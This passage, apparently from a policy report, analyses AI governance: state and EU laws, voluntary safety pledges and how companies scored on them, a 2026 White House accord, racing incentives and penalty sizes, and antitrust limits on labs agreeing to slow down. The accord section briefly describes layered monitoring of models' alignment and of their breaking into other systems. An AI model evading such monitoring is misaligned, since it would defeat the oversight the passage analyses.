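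McCandlish also blamed the 10²⁶-operation threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. KQED's explanation is different and doesn't depend on the models' size. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was probably well above the threshold. Our World in Data cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training it took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. But Epoch has no training compute figure for about half of the notable models in its database, and Anthropic says outsiders have generally overestimated its training compute.

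Nobody outside a company can be sure which of its models the law covers, because the report that a developer must publish at release doesn't have to include the amount of computation used to train the model. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the definition by January 1, 2027, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can check if a model is covered. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 with a definition based on size, although when he vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, he had warned that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (as quoted by KQED).

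### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law and is due to take effect in January 2027. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
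| Who must follow their own rules | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same developers | Companies that sign the code, for models that pose a "systemic risk" |
| Who checks | The attorney general, who can sue | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general, who can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What a breach costs | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the AI Act |

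European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A Claude model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European rules but not California's.

The difference in penalties is even larger. At its second-quarter rate, OpenAI would take in about $27 billion a year, so a 3% fine would be roughly $800 million, which could outweigh the gain from launching a few weeks early. The Commission was due to gain the power to impose such fines in August 2026 and is not known to have fined a frontier developer.

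The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California requires companies to publish information that European law requires them to give to regulators. The EU's AI Office can question a company about details that would never be made public, but outsiders see less than they do under California's law. The Midas Project could bring its complaint because it could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card.

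### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could replace all of the state rules, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Donald Trump issued an executive order that December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and whether the task force has sued over SB 53 is unconfirmed. The law was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to extend it, and no known federal statute overrides it.

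The companies' interests are mixed. A single national rule would spare them from complying with several state laws, and could bind competitors nationwide. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. Its own proposal for a federal law resembles SB 53. It would require companies to publish frameworks, and system cards when they release models, and would ban them from lying about compliance. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom offered California's law as a model for other states while there was no federal one.

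SB 53 allows California to let developers follow federal rules on reporting incidents instead of its own, provided the federal rules are equivalent or stricter. Congress could still override the whole law with a weaker standard, or without setting any standard.

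## Joint pledges by competing companies

A federal law could bind every American AI company at once, but Congress has not passed one. Rivals can also jointly promise to be careful, as in the two-lab example, so that none falls behind by keeping its word. AI companies have made several joint promises since 2023, and some of their employees have asked the government to intervene.

| Pledge or request | Who signed | What they promised or asked for | Who checks | What a breach costs |
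|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, then nine more by July 2024 | Eight promises, including to test models, protect them from theft and report on them | Nobody | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, with a few more later | To publish a safety framework, and to stop if a model's risk exceeds the company's own limit | Nobody | Reputation |
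| Pacing the Frontier letter, 2026 | Employees of OpenAI and other labs | Help from the US government in pacing AI progress | Nothing to check | Nothing |
| White House accord, September 29, 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | Internal controls, a monitoring team, an outside auditor and board oversight | The companies' own staff, auditors and directors | No set penalty |
| Paris Call, November 9, 2026 | Ten companies and six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No known inspector | No known penalty |

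A company that openly falls short of one of these pledges mostly risks embarrassment. If it lies about keeping a public promise, it may also be liable under consumer law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, accuses the company of making deceptive promises about safety.

### What the 2023 pledges changed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first White House list of commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

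In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the companies had kept the eight promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

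The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

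All 16 companies had published what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images, 92%, is misleadingly high because many of the companies made no models that generate either and got the points automatically.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. A company with excellent protection against theft might have good reasons to keep the details private. Still, at least one company had publicly met each of the three weight security requirements, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The wording of the promises also left a lot to judgment. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or about 76%, and the promises to "advance privacy" and protect children were especially hard to grade. Wang and colleagues are university researchers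 who want companies to disclose more, and their method gives higher scores for disclosure.

Even a company with a perfect score might have acted the same way without the pledge. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the promises more closely. They recommend that companies report publicly, six months after making a pledge, what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. The scores also end three months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

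### The frameworks that came out of Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding pledge to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name the level of risk they considered intolerable. Each company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. This was a joint version of Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause, except that each company chose its own risk limit.

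Twelve companies eventually published frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI. Six signatories, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had not. Publishing a framework also didn't guarantee that a company would follow it. Elon Musk's xAI set specific capability thresholds in a draft, then in July 2025 released Grok 4, which exceeded them on hacking tests. The final framework, published the next month, omitted those thresholds.

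SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

| | Median company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
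| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, one point ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. For the last column, SaferAI took the best score any company had earned on each criterion and combined them. Suppose one company scored 50% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 10% and 40%. Their averages would be 30% and 25%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would get 45%. Similarly, a real company could reach 54%, triple the median, with provisions that at least one competitor has already accepted. This weakens the excuse that competition makes stricter rules impossible, although a rule that is easy for one company to follow may be hard for another.

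The scores are low partly because the test is hard. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. One of its researchers helped write the standard it used, and SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. The study grades what companies promise, not whether they do it, so a company can score well on promises it ignores. Other graders rank the companies differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the project AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic's 34% is for the version of its policy that still contained the pledge to pause.

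Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This result matters more for the Seoul promise than the overall scores. Without a clear limit, nobody can tell when a company has passed it, so the promise to stop has little force.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies more broadly. For the summer 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including safety research and preparation for catastrophic risks. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The Summer 2026 index reported that four companies had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, which were supposed to stop competitors from loosening their rules one after another.

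The institute wants much stricter control of AI, and letter grades depend on what a panel thinks is important. The finding about pauses depends less on judgment, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. But it describes promises, and two of the four companies soon acted in the opposite direction when OpenAI paused in August 2026 and Anthropic paused in November.

### The calls to slow down

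By the summer of 2026, some employees no longer thought the companies could slow down by themselves. The Pacing the Frontier letter, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, asked the government for help. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, chief executives Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, but they signed no joint commitment.

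ABC News reported that Amodei wanted the leading labs to agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from democratic governments. Musk suggested that rivals test one another's models before release, and OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require the leading labs to let outside evaluators work inside them (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

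Musk's idea would use skilled testers, and as rivals they would have a strong incentive to find faults. They would also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, and they might learn something useful about how a competitor builds its models.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were meanwhile discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. According to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites, the talks began before Coxon resigned and grew out of a July essay by Google DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis. He wanted an American body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers.

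FINRA is a private organization, but much of its power comes from the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules, and brokers who deal with the public must belong to it. FINRA can fine these brokers or expel them, which ends their business with the public. An AI company that left a purely voluntary body could keep selling its models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the faults testers find.

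### The White House accord

Two weeks later, six companies and President Trump signed a joint pledge at the White House, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the companies. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

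*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not break into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that the problems it finds get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and a committee of independent directors receives all the reports. The arrangement resembles the internal audit that Schuett proposed, but adds an outside assessment.

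Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord tried to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of trusting self-policing so much after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the race.

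The accord's main limit, which Pascal raises last, is that a company can set up all four layers and still release models as fast as it likes. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but not to hold back a model that an auditor considers unsafe. On the day of the signing, Trump also promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, follows up on the accord. It has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot fine anyone. But it has warned AI companies that it will not tolerate late incident reports or a "failure to take responsibility", and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is building a system for such reports. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until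 February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force and the six companies agreed on five. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company must do |
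|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The last item is weaker than the rest because the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then.

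The companies must hire their auditors by the end of the year, but no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", which nobody has fully defined. There is also no deadline for fully implementing the controls and no clear penalty for missing any of the dates, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

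Each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards, so at first the auditor will have little to audit against. The company will also write those standards itself. If they are vague, an honest auditor could report full compliance and tell the directors very little about the danger. Neither the accord's four layers nor the December deadlines require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

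The accord may require little new from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI invited four outside organizations onto its premises in November, and one of them might be able to serve as its auditor, since the accord allows an "evaluator" in that role. Anthropic already has an outside firm check each year whether it followed its procedures. The deadlines could bring more change at Nvidia and at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SaferAI gave both Nvidia and xAI 16% overall, half of what it gave the two leaders.

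The Paris Call, from November, contains no dates. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France and Canada signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Google and Meta have signed the accord, which Microsoft has not. The Next Web reported that the Paris Call sets no common limits on risk and that a safety group thought it was too weak.

### How large a penalty has to be

The weakness of these pledges would matter less if companies kept voluntary promises even without a penalty for breaking them. The Anh Han and colleagues studied when companies would keep such promises, starting from a model in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In the model, two teams race for a large prize, each working either safely or unsafely. An unsafe team is *s* times as fast as a safe one, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Over time, teams copy whichever approach earns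 more.

This example sets *s* at 1.5 and the prize at 1, and ignores the small costs and gains along the way. Two safe teams each win half the time and earn 0.5 on average. Two unsafe teams also split the prize but reach it 1.5 times as fast, so in the same amount of time each would earn 0.75 multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster, 1 − *p*. Both teams are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe, provided *p* is above one third.

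But an unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 1.5 × (1 − *p*), while the safe team gets nothing. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, it earns an average of 0.25 by being safe and 1.125 × (1 − *p*) by being unsafe. Being safe then earns more only if *p* is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the teams end up racing unsafely, and all of them earn less than if they had all been safe.

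Han and colleagues added penalties in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). Punishing every unsafe team can prevent the harmful race, but it also slows useful work when the risk is low. Their alternative lets teams choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and punishes only signers that break it. In their short race, this led to good outcomes at every level of risk, whether the other teams or an outside institution punished them.

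The same numbers show roughly how large the penalty must be. Suppose *p* is 50%. Two teams that keep their agreement earn 0.5 each. A team that cheats while its rival keeps the agreement earns 0.75, so the penalty must be more than 0.25, a quarter of the prize. A team that expects its rival to cheat can expect to earn 0.375 by cheating too and nothing by keeping the agreement, so in that case the penalty would have to be more than 0.375.

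For a prize of $10 billion, those penalties are $2.5 billion and $3.75 billion. The largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and the White House accord sets no fines. Losing customers and staff can add to the penalty, but on this reasoning those losses would have to cost a company billions.

The model is simpler than the AI industry, and its simplifications can make a pledge look less useful or easier to enforce than it would be. It counts only the teams' own earnings, so it treats racing as beneficial when *p* is below one third, even if a disaster would also kill bystanders. It also assumes that cheating is discovered. The accord's auditors could help expose cheating, but a company that finds it has broken the accord has to tell only its own directors.

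Without a new law, the government could penalize a company for breaking a joint pledge, for instance by buying from other companies, as the Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic. But in that dispute the government was punishing a company for being too cautious, so an independent body with published rules would be a safer judge.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Companies that want a binding agreement risk violating the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. The act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts almost automatically find deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output illegal. A court can fine a company up to $100 million and send an executive to prison for up to ten years. Injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

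If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release nothing stronger until June, customers could claim that the three had limited output in violation of antitrust law, and safety might not be an adequate defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

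Many other kinds of cooperation are much safer legally. For example, labs can warn each other about a new way around their filters without limiting anyone's sales. A shared test that every model has to pass before release carries an intermediate legal risk. It may delay launches, but each company still picks its own release date and can compete to pass sooner.

The penalties that Han and colleagues recommend add to the difficulty, because labs that jointly refused to deal with a cheater could be accused of an illegal boycott. In the United States, an outside institution is therefore better suited than the companies to impose such penalties.

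Amodei proposes that governments help coordinate the labs. But official encouragement does not by itself make an agreement legal, and the task force cannot grant an exemption. Congress could, for example by protecting agreements on safety tests and limits on training while continuing to ban any discussion of prices or customers. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Without a law behind it, such an organization would have neither FINRA's power over its members nor clear protection from lawsuits.

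A quicker option is to ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. A favorable reply would reassure the companies, but customers and state governments could still sue. An antitrust exemption also has risks because large companies could write a safety standard that only they can afford to meet.

Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He is right about much of that work, because a company that slows down on its own has made no agreement with its rivals. OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's in November, for example, were separate decisions. Competition law is a poor excuse for skipping a test, but it becomes an obstacle when companies will wait only if their rivals promise to wait too.

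### Companies outside the pact

A legal agreement among American companies would still leave out their foreign competitors. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, and at least three Chinese signatories had published no framework when SaferAI counted. Trump describes AI as a race between the United States and China with no second place. The two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he made clear that he did not want to cooperate much further, asking "Why would I want to do anything?" when America was ahead.

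The further behind an outsider is, the less it threatens a pact. Suppose the members would need nine months to build their next model, and an outsider would match it six months later, in month 15. If the pact stretches their work to 12 months, they still finish three months ahead, but if it stretches to 18, the outsider finishes first. A modest slowdown can therefore work without everyone's consent. Amodei made this argument when he wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The argument fails if the outsider is close behind or can catch up by stealing the leaders' work.

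Amodei described a series of agreements, each harder to reach than the last, for countries that distrust each other. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next would require testing models for dangers like cyberattacks before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that can develop improved versions of itself. He compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

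Inspectors could count missile silos in satellite images, but those images can't show whether a data center's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Verifying a speed limit would require inspectors inside the buildings or reliable records from the chips, and rivals would have to trust them. Musk's plan to let competitors test each other's models includes "three or four of the leading Chinese companies", which would give each side some direct evidence about the other. But a company may not hand over its strongest models for testing.

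A pact could also let its members speed up if an outsider gets too close. Companies would find such a pact easier to sign, but it would have the same weakness as Anthropic's conditional promises to delay, because one careless competitor could release everyone from the pact. Members could reduce this risk by letting an independent body decide whether the outsider is that close.
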